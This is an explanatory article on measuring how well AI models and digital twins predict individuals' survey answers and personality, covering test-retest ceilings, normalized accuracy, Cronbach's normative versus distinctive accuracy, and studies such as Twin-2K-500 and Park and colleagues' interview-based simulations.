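In *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans*, the model's trait scores predicted outcomes such as substance use, political attitudes and physical health better than the friends' ratings did. The model's scores also predicted four of the 13 outcomes better than the volunteers' self-ratings did: activity on Facebook, substance use, field of study and social network size. On the other nine, the model had no advantage over the self-ratings.

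The volunteers' ratings of their own personalities predicted their substance use less well than the model's ratings did. Harari took this to mean that the model judged people's substance use more accurately than they did themselves, but the study didn't compare those judgments. The substance use figures came from the volunteers' own reports, so the model could hardly have known more about it than they did. A test of Harari's claim would ask people how much they expect to drink next month, rather than how conscientious they are.

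Two of the four results also concern behaviour on Facebook, which gives the model an advantage because the Likes came from there. Earlier work mentioned in the Cambridge account predicted demographic characteristics from Likes, so a trait score computed from them may contain some information about age or sex, which could help predict substance use or field of study. Adding age and sex to the regression alongside the trait scores would show how much of the model's advantage remains.

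Wright and colleagues report that the Michigan models' trait scores were also related to daily behaviour and mental health outcomes, but the university says researchers don't yet know whether AI could predict major outcomes such as health or career success better than self-reports. In the follow-up, the models' scores and the self-ratings were similarly related to other measures, except in two areas, antagonism towards others and rigid perfectionism. Either the models miss these qualities in a one-minute diary or people describe them inaccurately in themselves. Interviews by trainee clinical psychologists help somewhat in deciding which, since every area the models scored was related to difficulties that the interviewers found. But the interviewers also depended largely on what the participants told them.

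### What friends can see

One might expect people to judge their own antagonism poorly. In her essay for the National Humanities Center, Vazire gives two reasons why others sometimes see a trait better. First, friends have to guess at someone's fears and hopes, but they can watch how that person behaves from the outside. Second, people have too much at stake to judge themselves neutrally on very desirable or undesirable traits, such as intelligence, attractiveness or creativity.

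Friends are biased too, and in Vazire's research they rated participants more favorably than the participants rated themselves. But friends still tended to give higher ratings to the participants who scored higher on the objective measures. If three people each overrate a different colleague, the cleverest colleague can still get the highest rating, and a correlation measures this order. By contrast, the participants who rated themselves highest were not the ones who scored highest.

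Vazire tested her account in a laboratory, with measures that didn't depend on anyone's opinion of the participants' personalities. To measure anxiety, she had participants give a stern experimenter a speech about what they liked and disliked about their bodies, after he told them that experts would evaluate it. Coders then watched videos of the speeches for nervous movements of the hands and mouth. She also collected measures of self-esteem, talkativeness, assertiveness, intelligence and creativity.

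Participants judged their own anxiety and self-esteem more accurately than their friends did, and friends judged the participants' intelligence and creativity more accurately. The two did not differ in accuracy on talkativeness and assertiveness, although Vazire's account predicts that friends judge outward behaviour better. The evidence for friends' advantage is therefore stronger for traits that people care about than for traits that others can see. Nervous movements during one strange speech are a narrow measure of anxiety, even if better than another questionnaire.

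If Vazire is right, the material a model has matters. A diary contains the events a person chose to mention, told from her side, so a model that reads it is closer to her position than to a friend's. It has little access to what gives friends their advantage, such as how she sounds in a meeting or whether people laugh at her jokes. Likes are traces of behaviour, and a record of meetings or messages would be closer still to what colleagues see. Intelligence and creativity would be good traits for comparing such a model's ratings with people's self-ratings, because a researcher can check both against performance on tasks.

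### The feeling of being known

Many people who say that a chatbot knows them have run none of these tests. They have only read a description of themselves and found it true. In 1949 the American psychologist Bertram Forer showed that people can also find a generic description true of themselves. He gave 39 students a personality test and a week later handed each of them the same sketch, which he said was based on their individual results. He had taken most of its sentences from an astrology book. It told them, for instance, that they needed other people to like them, and that they were outgoing at some times and reserved at others. The students rated how well the sketch described them, from 0 to 5, and the average was 4.26.

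Psychologists call this the Barnum effect, after the showman P. T. Barnum. The sentences in the sketch are true of nearly everyone, so they are accurate but don't distinguish one person from another. The students had also just taken a test, so they had reason to think the sketch was about them. A chatbot user has a similar reason because she knows the model has her conversations. In the Elon survey, 39% of users agreed that AI understands them better than most people, but some of them may have been reacting to statements that would fit any user.

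Researchers can test whether a chatbot's portraits seem accurate only because their wording is general enough to fit almost anyone. The chatbot writes a portrait of each of, say, a hundred users from their stored conversations. Each user then reads five unlabeled portraits, her own and four of strangers, rates how well each one fits her, and picks the one she thinks is hers. If users rate the strangers' portraits as highly as their own and only about one in five picks correctly, their sense of being known comes from the general wording.

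Blashki would probably have passed, because his summary mentioned AI tools for general practice and planetary health, and few people work on both. But he had told ChatGPT this himself, and a portrait can be specific just by repeating what the user typed. To rule this out, the researcher would have to remove everything the user explicitly said about herself and check what remains against something outside the conversations. For the accountant, that could be her colleagues' ratings of how often she argues, collected before she sees the portrait.

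## People's own consistency as the ceiling on prediction

The agreement figures for Likes and diaries all use one questionnaire as the standard, but people don't always give the same answer twice. Suppose the accountant answers 100 yes-or-no questions in March and again in April, and 82 of her answers match. A model correctly predicts 72 of her March answers. It seems harsh to count all 28 misses against the model when she changed 18 answers herself.

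Many researchers therefore divide the model's accuracy by the person's test-retest consistency, which is how often she gives the same answer when someone asks her the same question again later. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, who had their participants retake the surveys after two weeks, call the result normalized accuracy:

normalized accuracy = model's accuracy ÷ person's test-retest consistency

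The accountant's model scores 0.72 ÷ 0.82, or 0.88. A score of 1 would mean that the model reproduces her March answers as well as her April answers do. It would not mean that the model knows her as well as she knows herself, and scores above 1 are possible.

### The retest in Twin-2K-500

*Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset for building and testing digital twins, which are models set up to answer as a specific person, using data about that person. In January 2025 the researchers recruited 2,509 American adults through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Of these, 2,058 completed all four waves of surveys, which took almost two and a half hours in total. In the first three waves, participants answered 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning ability and attitudes to money. The questions included 16 well-known experiments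 on decision-making and a pricing study in which people said whether they would buy each of 40 products at a given price.

The fourth wave, which opened two weeks after the third, repeated the experiments and the pricing study, 88 questions in all. Some experiments have several versions. In one experiment, participants judge a physician's decision to operate after reading either that the operation succeeded or that it failed. Each person got the same version both times, so a changed answer can't be due to a different question.

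To make the twins, Toubia and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4.1-mini each participant's other answers as text and had it answer the 88 questions as that person. They scored the twins and the fourth wave in the same way, against the participant's first answers. On a yes-or-no question, an answer scores 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't. On a scale, a near miss gets partial credit:

accuracy = 1 − (distance between the two answers ÷ range of the scale)

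If a person picks 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her digital twin picks 6, for example, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), a later study with the same participants, explains this calculation.

Averaged over 17 tasks, the participants' test-retest consistency was 81.7% and the twins' accuracy was 71.7%, which gives a normalized accuracy of about 0.88. Partial credit inflates this figure. Random guessing scored 59.2%, which is a normalized accuracy of 0.72. The twins covered 56% of the distance from random guessing to the participants' own consistency.

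People's inconsistency can't account for some of the twins' errors. One question was about a vaccine with a 5% chance of killing the person who takes it, against a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it. About 45% of the participants refused the vaccine, but only 4% of the twins did. In another task, all the twins chose the strategy most likely to win, while only about 30% of the participants did.

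Changing the model has made little difference so far. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, ran the same 17 tasks on six other models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Google's Gemma 4. The models' accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%. Zhang and Ma did not test the strongest commercial models of 2026.

### Why a perfect forecaster beats the retest

Suppose each answer on a numerical scale consists of a stable part, which is the same every time the person answers, and noise, which changes each time and is unrelated to the stable part. Reliability, written ρ, is the share of the variance in people's answers that comes from the stable part.

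If everyone answers twice, the two sets of answers have only the stable part in common, so the correlation between them is ρ. A perfect forecaster would know each person's stable part exactly. Her forecasts would have a higher correlation with one set of answers:

*r*(stable part, answer) = standard deviation of stable part ÷ standard deviation of answers = √ρ

If people's two sets of answers correlate at ρ = .81, a perfect forecaster's predictions correlate .90 with either set. The forecaster's correlation is higher because her predictions contain no noise, whereas both sets of answers do.

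Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, derives the same bound for average ratings of films, music and speech recordings, where the noise is disagreement between raters. He had no public dataset in which people had rated the same items twice, so he split the raters in half, calculated the bound from one half and compared its square with the correlation between the two halves. If the formula is right, the two should be equal. They were .73 and .73 for films, and .26 and .30 for one set of speech recordings.

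The 81.7% in Twin-2K-500 is an accuracy with partial credit, not a reliability of 0.817. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, calculated the reliability from 49 of the repeated questions. They first subtracted the average answer to each question, because differences between questions would otherwise raise the correlation. The remaining scores correlated .61 between the two occasions, so a perfect forecaster's predictions could correlate at most .78 with the answers. If a model's forecasts correlated .50 with the answers, dividing by the retest correlation of .61 would give a score of 0.82, but dividing by the .78 maximum would give only 0.64.

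The effect is easier to see with yes-or-no answers. Suppose someone repeatedly asks the accountant whether she would take a pay cut for shorter hours, and she says yes 80% of the time, with each answer independent of the others. The chance that any two of her answers match is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 for two yeses plus 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for two noes, or 68%. A model that always predicts yes is right 80% of the time, so its normalized accuracy is 0.80 ÷ 0.68, or about 1.18.

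| How often she gives her usual answer | How often she repeats herself | Accuracy of always predicting her usual answer | Normalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 60% | 52% | 60% | 1.15 |
| 80% | 68% | 80% | 1.18 |
| 90% | 82% | 90% | 1.10 |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

A person's retest consistency is a true ceiling on prediction only if she always gives the same answer or answers at random. Otherwise, a forecaster can exceed it just by knowing what she usually says.

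The true ceiling also can't be calculated from the average consistency. If all the questions in Twin-2K-500 had been yes-or-no, people who gave their usual answer 90% of the time on every question would have had a consistency of about 82% and a ceiling of 90%. People who never changed their answer on 63% of the questions and answered the rest at random would have had the same consistency, but a ceiling of about 82%. The twins' 71.7% accuracy would be 80% of the first ceiling and 88% of the second. Researchers would have to ask the same questions several more times to find out which ceiling is closer to the truth.

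### The self-forecast as the fair rival

A normalized accuracy of 1.18 means that the model matched the accountant's March answers better than her own April answers did, but it doesn't show that the model knows her better than she knows herself. When she answers again in April, she is thinking about her pay and her hours, not trying to predict what she said in March. In the fourth wave of Twin-2K-500, participants likewise answered the questions afresh, and Toubia and colleagues treated the new answers as if they were predictions of the earlier ones.

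The accountant can average out her own noise, as the model does, if a researcher asks what she usually answers. If she correctly says "yes, about 80% of the time", her expected Brier score is 0.16. If the researcher instead treats her latest answer as a certain forecast of the next one, the expected score is 0.32, twice as bad. A model that always forecasts yes with certainty gets 0.20, which is better than her repeat answers but worse than her self-forecast. Even a model that forecast 80% would only tie with her.

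On a numerical scale she could average several of her earlier answers. If the noise is independent each time, the average of *k* earlier answers correlates with a new answer as follows:

*r* = ρ ÷ √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*k*)

With the reliability that Ahn and colleagues found, one earlier answer correlates .61 with a new answer, and the average of four correlates .73, close to the limit of .78. They also estimated that a single earlier answer captures only 58% of the stable views people hold on particular questions, apart from any general tendency to answer high or low, because the answer itself contains noise. A self-forecast might capture some of the rest.

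Researchers would have to test whether people can report their usual answer. The students whose own forecasts implied a 90% turnout had a poor idea of what they usually do. People may know their usual opinions better than their usual good deeds, but the accountant could still call herself firmly in favour of shorter hours after wavering for months. A proper study would score both her forecast and the model's against her answers on several later occasions.

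The retest is still useful as a minimum standard. It contains noise that a good self-forecast could remove, so a model that falls short of it probably also falls short of the person's self-knowledge. The digital twins fell ten points short of the retest.

### What moves the retest figure

A model's normalized accuracy depends on how long researchers wait before repeating the questions, even if its forecasts stay the same. *Test-retest reliability of the HEXACO-100*, a study of a personality questionnaire, cites earlier work by Kosinski and colleagues in which the typical correlation between first and second answers to single questions fell from .70 after one day to .63 after four weeks. A model whose forecasts correlated .50 with the first answers would score 0.71 against the one-day retest and 0.79 against the four-week retest. Two studies with different intervals therefore can't be compared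 on normalized scores alone. The interval also varied within Twin-2K-500, where some questions first appeared in January and others in mid-February. Ahn and colleagues put the median interval at about four weeks.

If people answer the same questions again after a short interval, they may remember what they said and repeat it. This raises their consistency and lowers the model's normalized accuracy, even though a remembered answer is not evidence of a settled opinion. In the HEXACO study, Big Five scores were about equally stable over two weeks and two months, which suggests that memory has little effect after two weeks. But those scores average many similar questions, and people may well remember a single striking question for longer, such as one about a vaccine that kills one person in 20.

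Over a long interval, people may really change. *Test–retest stability of patient experience items*, a study of a survey about family doctors, points out that some patients could have seen a doctor again between the two questionnaires. If a patient rates her doctor lower after a bad appointment, the retest counts her new answer as inconsistency, even though she did not answer carelessly. When the first answer is the criterion, as in Twin-2K-500, real change lowers the person's consistency but does not affect the model's accuracy, so the model looks better by comparison. When the criterion is a later answer, the person and the model both have to predict the change, and the person may have an advantage because she knows her own plans.

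Retesting people over many different intervals can separate random error from real change, which a single retest can't do. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* applies this method to measures of people's willingness to take risks. Its model of how the correlation between test and retest changes with time has three parameters: the share of the differences between people that isn't random error, the share that is open to change, and how fast that change happens. If the correlation is low even for the shortest intervals, most of the inconsistency is random error. If it starts high and then falls, people are changing.

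The figure also depends on who takes part. About 18% of the people who completed the first wave of Twin-2K-500 did not complete all four. Those who stayed were probably more careful than those who left, so a wider population might be less consistent. A model with the same accuracy would then have a higher normalized score.

High consistency is also no guarantee that an answer is true, since the accountant may play down her quarrels every time someone asks.

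### When there is no settled preference

In the risk review, reliability averaged .61 for people's descriptions of their own willingness to take risks and .25 for behavioural tasks, in which people make risky choices. Even a perfect forecaster's predictions could therefore correlate at most .78 with a single self-description and .50 with a single task result. Among measures of how often people take particular risks, reliability was .91 for smoking and .18 for ethical matters.

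Low reliability can have a harmless explanation. Reliability measures how well answers distinguish people from one another, so if everyone has nearly the same attitude, even a little noise will hide the differences between them. A person may also misread a question or rush through it. But she may also have no fixed attitude and work out an answer each time from whatever comes to mind. In that case, a model that fails to predict her answer hasn't missed a hidden preference.

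Group figures can hide individual inconsistency. In Twin-2K-500, 45.1% of participants refused the vaccine the first time and 44.8% the second, and average demand for the 40 products was nearly the same in both waves. Many individuals could still have changed their minds in opposite directions.

What counts as noise also depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose the accountant says she would take the pay cut when asked after a bad day at work, but refuses when asked after a good one. To a researcher who doesn't know about her days, her answers are noise. A chatbot that she tells about each day could predict them, and might beat √ρ, because that bound assumes that forecasts are unrelated to the noise. This is the best case for a model that follows someone from day to day. But the accountant also knows what sort of day she has had, so the test would still need her own forecast of what she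 will say on good days and on bad ones.

If a person has no settled view on a yes-or-no question, the right forecast of her answer is 50%, and she can make that forecast herself by saying she doesn't know. She would then be judging herself accurately, even if her answer changed on a retest. If she says she is sure and then changes her answer the following week, she has misjudged herself, and a model's 50% forecast would have been more accurate than her own on that question.

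## Knowledge of the person or knowledge of people in general

A retest gives some idea of how well a forecaster could do, but it doesn't show how well one can do without knowing anything about the person. Such a forecaster often does surprisingly well, because people resemble one another. A description of the accountant as punctual and calm is probably right, but, like Forer's personality sketch, it would probably also be right about the woman at the next desk.

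### Matching the average and matching the person

Suppose the accountant and many of her colleagues rate themselves from 1 to 7 on four statements, and two forecasters guess her ratings. Forecaster A has never heard of her and guesses her colleagues' average rating for each statement. Forecaster B has worked beside her for years but guesses a little too low for everyone.

| Statement | Average accountant | This accountant | A's guess | B's guess |
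|---|---|---|---|---|
| I meet deadlines | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| I enjoy working in a team | 5 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| I argue in meetings | 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| I forget appointments | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

A's and B's guesses are both off by one point on average, so with partial credit for near misses they have the same accuracy, 0.833. A's guesses even correlate .60 with her ratings across the four statements. But only B's guesses reflect the two ways she differs from most accountants, that she likes teamwork less and argues more.

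The American psychologist Lee Cronbach analysed this problem in the 1950s. Experimenters at the time asked a judge to fill in a questionnaire as another person would, and they took a close match as a sign of empathy. Cronbach (1954), in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, showed that the judge's squared error, averaged over many people, is the sum of four parts:

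- elevation, the gap between the judge's general level on the scale and everyone's (B's only fault)
- differential elevation, errors about who gives higher or lower ratings overall
- stereotype accuracy, errors about the average answer to each question
- differential accuracy, errors about how each person departs from those averages

Only differential elevation and differential accuracy involve telling one person from another, so Cronbach warned that a total score can mislead. Someone who uses the scale in the typical way will tend to look like both a good judge of others and an easy person to judge, even if none of the people involved have ever met.

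Psychologists now usually speak of normative accuracy, the match with the average person, and distinctive accuracy, the match with what sets this person apart. Tissera, Lydon and Human (2022), in *Is what is beautiful good and still more accurately understood?*, explain the terms with an invented pair, Paige and Tyler. Paige has normative accuracy if she sees the ways in which Tyler is like most people, for example that he is more outgoing than careless. She has distinctive accuracy if she also sees that, compared with most people, he is more shy than reliable. The statistical method they use, the social accuracy model, estimates both at once from many ratings. In its simplest form it is:

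Paige's rating = *a* + *b* × average person's rating + *c* × (Tyler's rating − average person's rating)

Here *b* measures normative accuracy and *c* measures distinctive accuracy. Tissera and colleagues point out that a high *b* is hard to interpret. Paige may be applying what she knows about people in general, or she may have noticed that Tyler is typical.

In *Intrapersonal Behavioral Coordination and Expressive Accuracy During First Impressions*, people's impressions of a stranger matched the average person's profile (*b* = .64) more closely than the stranger's distinctive traits (*c* = .12). The gap was smaller for qualities that are easy to observe (.43 and .16) and larger for less visible ones (.85 and .08). People meeting a stranger apparently fill in what they can't see from their idea of the average person. A chatbot that has read about someone's work but never her family life could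 well do the same.

### When guessing the average beats real insight

Relying on the average is often the best policy. Cronbach gives the example of a teacher who estimates her pupils' IQs. Suppose the true scores average 100 with a standard deviation of 16, the teacher has the average right, and her estimates correlate *r* with the true scores. If her estimates have a standard deviation of *s*, then:

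average squared error = *s*² + 16² − 2 × *r* × *s* × 16

The error is smallest when *s* is *r* × 16. With a correlation of .40, that means a standard deviation of 6.4.

| Teacher's estimates | Standard deviation of estimates | Typical error (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 for every pupil | 0 | 16.0 IQ points |
| Cautious differences | 6.4 | 14.7 |
| Differences as large as the real ones | 16 | 17.5 |

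A teacher whose estimates of her pupils' scores vary as much as the real scores can have some insight into her pupils and still make larger errors than a colleague who writes down the average, 100, for everybody. Such estimates are more accurate than guessing the average only if they correlate above .50 with the real scores. Cronbach cites evidence from his fellow psychologist N. L. Gage that judges predicted a stranger's answers better when they described the typical member of his group than when they tried to describe him as an individual.

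A forecaster who says nothing specific about anyone can therefore get a better accuracy score than one who does, so the score needs to be compared with that of a forecast made without any information about the person.

### Nineteen studies of digital twins

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made this comparison on a large scale in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited participants from the Twin-2K-500 dataset to take part in 19 new studies between April and June 2025, on topics including politics, privacy, luxury goods and hiring by algorithm. In total, 1,784 people took part, most of them in several studies. The researchers listed 164 outcomes in advance, such as how willing someone was to share a particular news article or apply for a particular job. Some of the questions were entirely new, which reduces the risk that the typical answers were in the language model's training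 data.

Each person's digital twin then answered the same questions. The twin was the language model GPT-4.1, prompted with the person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, around 128,000 characters of text. Peng and colleagues also tested three forecasts that used less information: random answers, the same model with no personal data, and the same model with only 14 demographic facts such as age, income, religion and political party.

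| Information used | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | .001 |
| The model alone | 0.734 | .080 |
| The model and 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | .145 |
| The model and over 500 answers | 0.748 | .197 |

Random answers score 0.629 because near misses earn partial credit. Nearly all the model's improvement over that score came from its general knowledge of how people answer. Giving it the 500 answers raised accuracy by 0.014 compared with giving it no personal data, and their advantage over the 14 demographic facts was too small to distinguish from chance. The correlation, however, rose at every step.

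Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation separately for each outcome, across all the people who answered, so it measures whether twins give higher answers when their humans do. A forecaster who predicts the same answer for everyone gets no credit, however good that answer is. In their study of 1,000 people, Park and colleagues instead correlated each person's answers with the model's across many questions. A forecaster can score well on this measure by knowing the average answers, as forecaster A's .60 shows. *Accuracy in Judging Others' Personalities* calls Peng's kind of measure trait accuracy and Park's profile accuracy. Profile correlations are usually much higher, so the two can't be compared directly.

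The model alone has a small correlation of .080 because participants in some studies saw different versions of a question, and the model's answers changed with the wording. Part of the twins' correlation of .197 may also come from these differences in wording rather than from anything about the individuals.

Accuracy and correlation can diverge because accuracy measures how close predictions are to people's answers, while correlation measures how well they track people's positions relative to one another. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people with similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins answer 3 for both, so each is one point off. Full twins answer 3 and 5, which are also one point off, but they put the two people in the right order. On the real question about control, correlation was 0.105 for the demographic twins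 and 0.555 for the full twins, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907.

Cronbach's formula also implies that a forecast that correlates *r* with the outcome removes only *r*² of the squared error left by the average, even with the ideal amount of variation. At a correlation of .197, it removes 4% of the squared error and makes the typical error about 2% smaller. The twins did capture something about individuals, but correlations this low can hardly improve accuracy.

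The twins' answers also varied less than people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues count this as a distortion, which it is if the aim is to simulate a population. But if the aim is to forecast one person's answer, forecasts that correlate at .20 with people's actual answers should vary only about a fifth as much as those answers. Rescaling the twins' answers to vary as much as people's would probably make the individual forecasts worse.

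The twins were also more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. Peng and colleagues suspect that the training data represent some of these groups better. The result for moderates may have a simpler explanation, since predictions near the middle of the scale will be closest to the answers of people who are in the middle.

The correlations might be weak because of the model or because of the data about each person. To find out, Peng and colleagues trained XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees, on some participants' real answers to each new question and had it predict the rest. Even with 650 people to learn from and all 500 answers from each, its correlation stayed below .29. The 500 answers apparently contain fairly little information about how a person will answer an unrelated question. Changing the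 language model also made little difference. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, DeepSeek and several Gemini models up to Gemini 3 Pro, but GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off had the best overall result, at .232. The study does not cover models released in 2026.

A separate test with different people also suggests that extra personal detail adds little. The website *Can you out-predict the AI?* describes how 27 language models predicted the reactions of 1,511 Serbian participants to 56 social media posts each. More detailed descriptions of the participants barely helped the models. The best model got 67% right, while a much simpler program that learned which words go with which reactions got 69%.

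### A score with a floor and a ceiling

Normalized accuracy corrects for the ceiling but leaves the floor at zero. A score that corrects for both is:

corrected score = (accuracy − base rate) ÷ (ceiling − base rate)

The corrected score is 0 for a forecaster who knows only the base rate and 1 for the best possible forecaster. Suppose 90 of 100 accountants stay at their firm, the best possible forecaster would be right about 97 of them, and a model is right about 93. Predicting that everyone will stay would be right about 90, so the model gets 3 more right out of a possible 7. Its corrected score is 3 ÷ 7, or 0.43, while its normalized accuracy is 93 ÷ 97, or 0.96. A model that is right about 88 has a corrected score of −0.29, because it does worse than predicting that everyone will stay, which requires no information about the individual accountants.

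Peng and colleagues did not repeat their 164 outcomes, so the study has no ceiling of its own. The 81.7% consistency from Twin-2K-500 comes from different questions, but it can stand in to show how much the choice of floor matters:

| Floor | Floor's accuracy | Corrected score of the full twins |
|---|---|---|
| Zero (normalized accuracy) | 0 | 0.92 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.63 |
| The model alone | 0.734 | 0.17 |
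| The model and demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.03 |

The same twins are 92% or 3% of the way to the ceiling, depending on the floor. Random answers may be a reasonable floor for judging whether the twins are useful for surveys. A test of whether a model knows a particular person should use a floor that includes everything a forecaster could predict without data about her as an individual. Her age and income are facts about her, but she shares them with millions of people, so whether they belong in the floor is a matter of judgment.

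Even 0.17 may make the twins look better than they are, because the model without personal data is a poor substitute for a base rate taken from people's actual answers. The full twins' average answer to a question differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, and the model without personal data probably had similar errors. A forecaster who knew the real averages might have predicted answers better than either.

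When the floor and ceiling are close together, small errors in either change the corrected score a great deal. If the true ceiling were 0.90, for instance, the twins' 0.17 would fall to 0.08. The score also needs a new floor and ceiling for every set of questions, so it can't be carried over from one study to another.

### How much data general knowledge is worth

A great deal of information about people may add little to a forecast. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which the sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict how American families would be doing when a child was 15. They had survey data with nearly 13,000 variables on more than 4,000 families, collected from the child's birth to the age of nine. The best models explained about 20% of the variation in school grades and material hardship and about 5% in the other four outcomes, which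 included eviction and job loss. They did only slightly better than a simple formula with four predictors. The contest did not include forecasts by the families, so it does not show whether they could have done better.

The teams had to learn every pattern from the families' data. A language model already has a rough idea of how people live before anyone gives it a dataset, and Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, propose a way to measure what that idea is worth. They ask how many real people an ordinary statistical model would have to learn from before it predicts as well as the language model. They call this number the equivalent sample size:

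*N*\* = the smallest *N* at which the error of a model trained on *N* people ≤ the error of the language model

Gao and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the 2021 round of the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running American household survey. For each respondent, GPT-4 received a short description with details such as age, occupation, state, marital status, health and religion. It then predicted one thing about that person, for instance whether she owned her home. The survey data came out in October 2024, after GPT-4's training data ended, so it could hardly have memorised the answers. Gao and colleagues trained two kinds of statistical model for comparison and report the lowest equivalent sample size compatible with the data at 95% confidence:

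| Outcome | Equivalent sample size is at least |
|---|---|
| Owning a home | 590 to 676 people |
| Drinking alcohol | 41 to 59 |
| Hourly wage | 17 to 20 |
| Smoking | 1 |

GPT-4's general knowledge took the place of data from hundreds of respondents on home ownership and perhaps none on smoking. The result depends on which statistical model GPT-4 is compared with, and GPT-4 is old by now, although Meta's Llama 3 models performed similarly. In a similar comparison, Peng and colleagues found that their twins matched XGBoost trained on about 180 people when measured by correlation, but on only about 75 when measured by accuracy.

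The equivalent sample size measures a model's knowledge of people in general. GPT-4 used facts about each respondent, but only to place her among similar people, such as married engineers in their thirties, who often own their homes. Each respondent already knew whether she smoked or owned a home, so these results don't cover anything people don't know about themselves.

### Winning with one stranger's report

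When people forecast their own feelings, one stranger's experience can be a better guide than their imagination, even though a model that has seen only one person can only predict that everybody else will be the same. The Harvard psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed this in 2009 with two experiments (Time, 2009).

In one study, 33 undergraduate women each had a five-minute speed date, and 25 of them first predicted how much they would enjoy it. Before predicting, some saw the man's photograph and a short profile, while others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed a date with him, on a scale from 1 to 100. The women who saw the other woman's rating made errors 49% smaller. According to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, Gilbert gave each woman the information she had missed after the forecasts, so they all went into the date knowing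 the same things. With only 25 forecasts, the exact percentage is uncertain.

In the other experiment, 88 students wrote a story and learned that a peer would use it to sort them into one of three personality types. Half forecast their feelings from descriptions of the types. The other half made their forecasts knowing only how one earlier student had felt about receiving the most negative type. Everyone then received that type, and forecasting errors were 63% smaller in the group given the earlier student's report than in the group given the descriptions.

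Most people did not believe the method would work. After the speed dates, 84% of the women thought a profile would serve them better for a future date. Walsh and Ayton (2009) use Gilbert's term for the method, surrogation, which means relying on the feelings of people who are having the experience instead of on imagination.

A stranger's reaction to an event should predict a person's own reaction better when people's reactions vary less. If reactions have a standard deviation of σ, and the stranger is a random member of the same group, the average squared error of using her reaction as the forecast is 2σ². Using the average reaction of *k* strangers reduces it to σ² + σ²/*k*. With a standard deviation of 15 points on the enjoyment scale, the typical error is 21 points for one stranger's rating and 15 for the average of many. One stranger's rating is therefore more accurate than the forecast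 of a woman who is typically off by 25 points when she imagines her own reaction. If the standard deviation is 30, the stranger's rating is typically off by 42 points, and the woman's own forecast is better.

Gilbert argues that people's tastes are mostly similar. People everywhere prefer warmth to cold and friends to enemies, and friends and neighbours tend to share even more tastes. He is less certain about marriage, where the only stranger who could help would be someone who had been married to the same person. Even that person's experience might not apply, since Gilbert told Time that he is quite different with his present wife than he was with his first. General knowledge of people is least useful in cases like this, where few people have had the same experience.

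The experiments don't support the line in Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009) that "Other people know more about our happiness than we do". The woman who rated her date knew nothing about the next woman and was only describing her own evening. This is especially clear in the second experiment, where the reports came from unrelated students and couldn't indicate which of the new students would mind the verdict more. In both experiments, the participants themselves made the predictions. One stranger's rating made them better at predicting their own feelings, so they had lacked a piece of information, like Jolie before her genetic test.

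A win of this kind still has some value. If the accountant believes she is immune to a pressure that affects nearly everyone, and a model that treats her as ordinary predicts her behavior correctly, then its forecast contains a truth about her that she has missed. That matters to anyone deciding whether to take the model's advice. But the model would have made the same forecast for any of her colleagues, so it is hard to say that it knows her.

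The two kinds of knowledge can't be fully separated, since a model can only interpret the accountant's diary through patterns it has learned from other people. A researcher can still test how much of a forecast is about her by scoring it against other people's outcomes as well as her own. In the four-statement example, forecasters A and B both have an accuracy of 0.833 for the accountant, but for a colleague who is average in every way, A's accuracy is 1 and B's is 0.75. Across many people, a forecaster who knows individuals should be more accurate when each forecast is scored against the person it was made for than when the researcher shuffles the forecasts among them.

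The comparison with the self-forecast also changes if the person sees the base rate first. In a study that Cronbach cites, judges estimated what share of people would pass each question in an ability test. The correlation between the worst judges' estimates and the real pass rates rose from .56 to .73 after the researchers told the judges the difficulty of a few questions. For the best judges, it rose only from .73 to .77. If the accountant learns that nine in ten of her colleagues stay each year before she makes her forecast, the model loses any advantage that came only from that figure.

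## Simulations of individuals built from interviews and surveys

The digital twins described so far worked from answers to set questions. Park and colleagues simulated more than a thousand Americans, partly to find out whether a person reveals more by talking freely for two hours. The 2024 version of their study became known for finding that simulations based on interviews reproduced participants' survey answers 85% as accurately as the participants themselves did two weeks later. In 2026 the team heavily revised the paper and renamed it *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. The researchers now use a much newer language model, leave out survey questions that the interview had practically asked, and emphasize raw accuracy over normalized accuracy.

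### How the study worked

In the summer of 2024, 1,052 American adults completed both rounds of the study. A recruitment firm selected them using quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party. Each participant first talked for about two hours to an AI interviewer, which spoke its questions aloud and transcribed the replies. The questions came from the American Voices Project, an existing programme of life-story interviews, so the team could not tailor them to what it wanted to predict. The script opens by asking for the person's life story and goes on to work, health, money, the police and politics. After each reply, a language model chose whether to ask a follow-up question or move on. Participants spoke about 6,500 words on average.

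The participants then answered core questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey on subjects from religion to government spending. They also filled in a Big Five questionnaire, played five games for real money and took part in five short experiments. About two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

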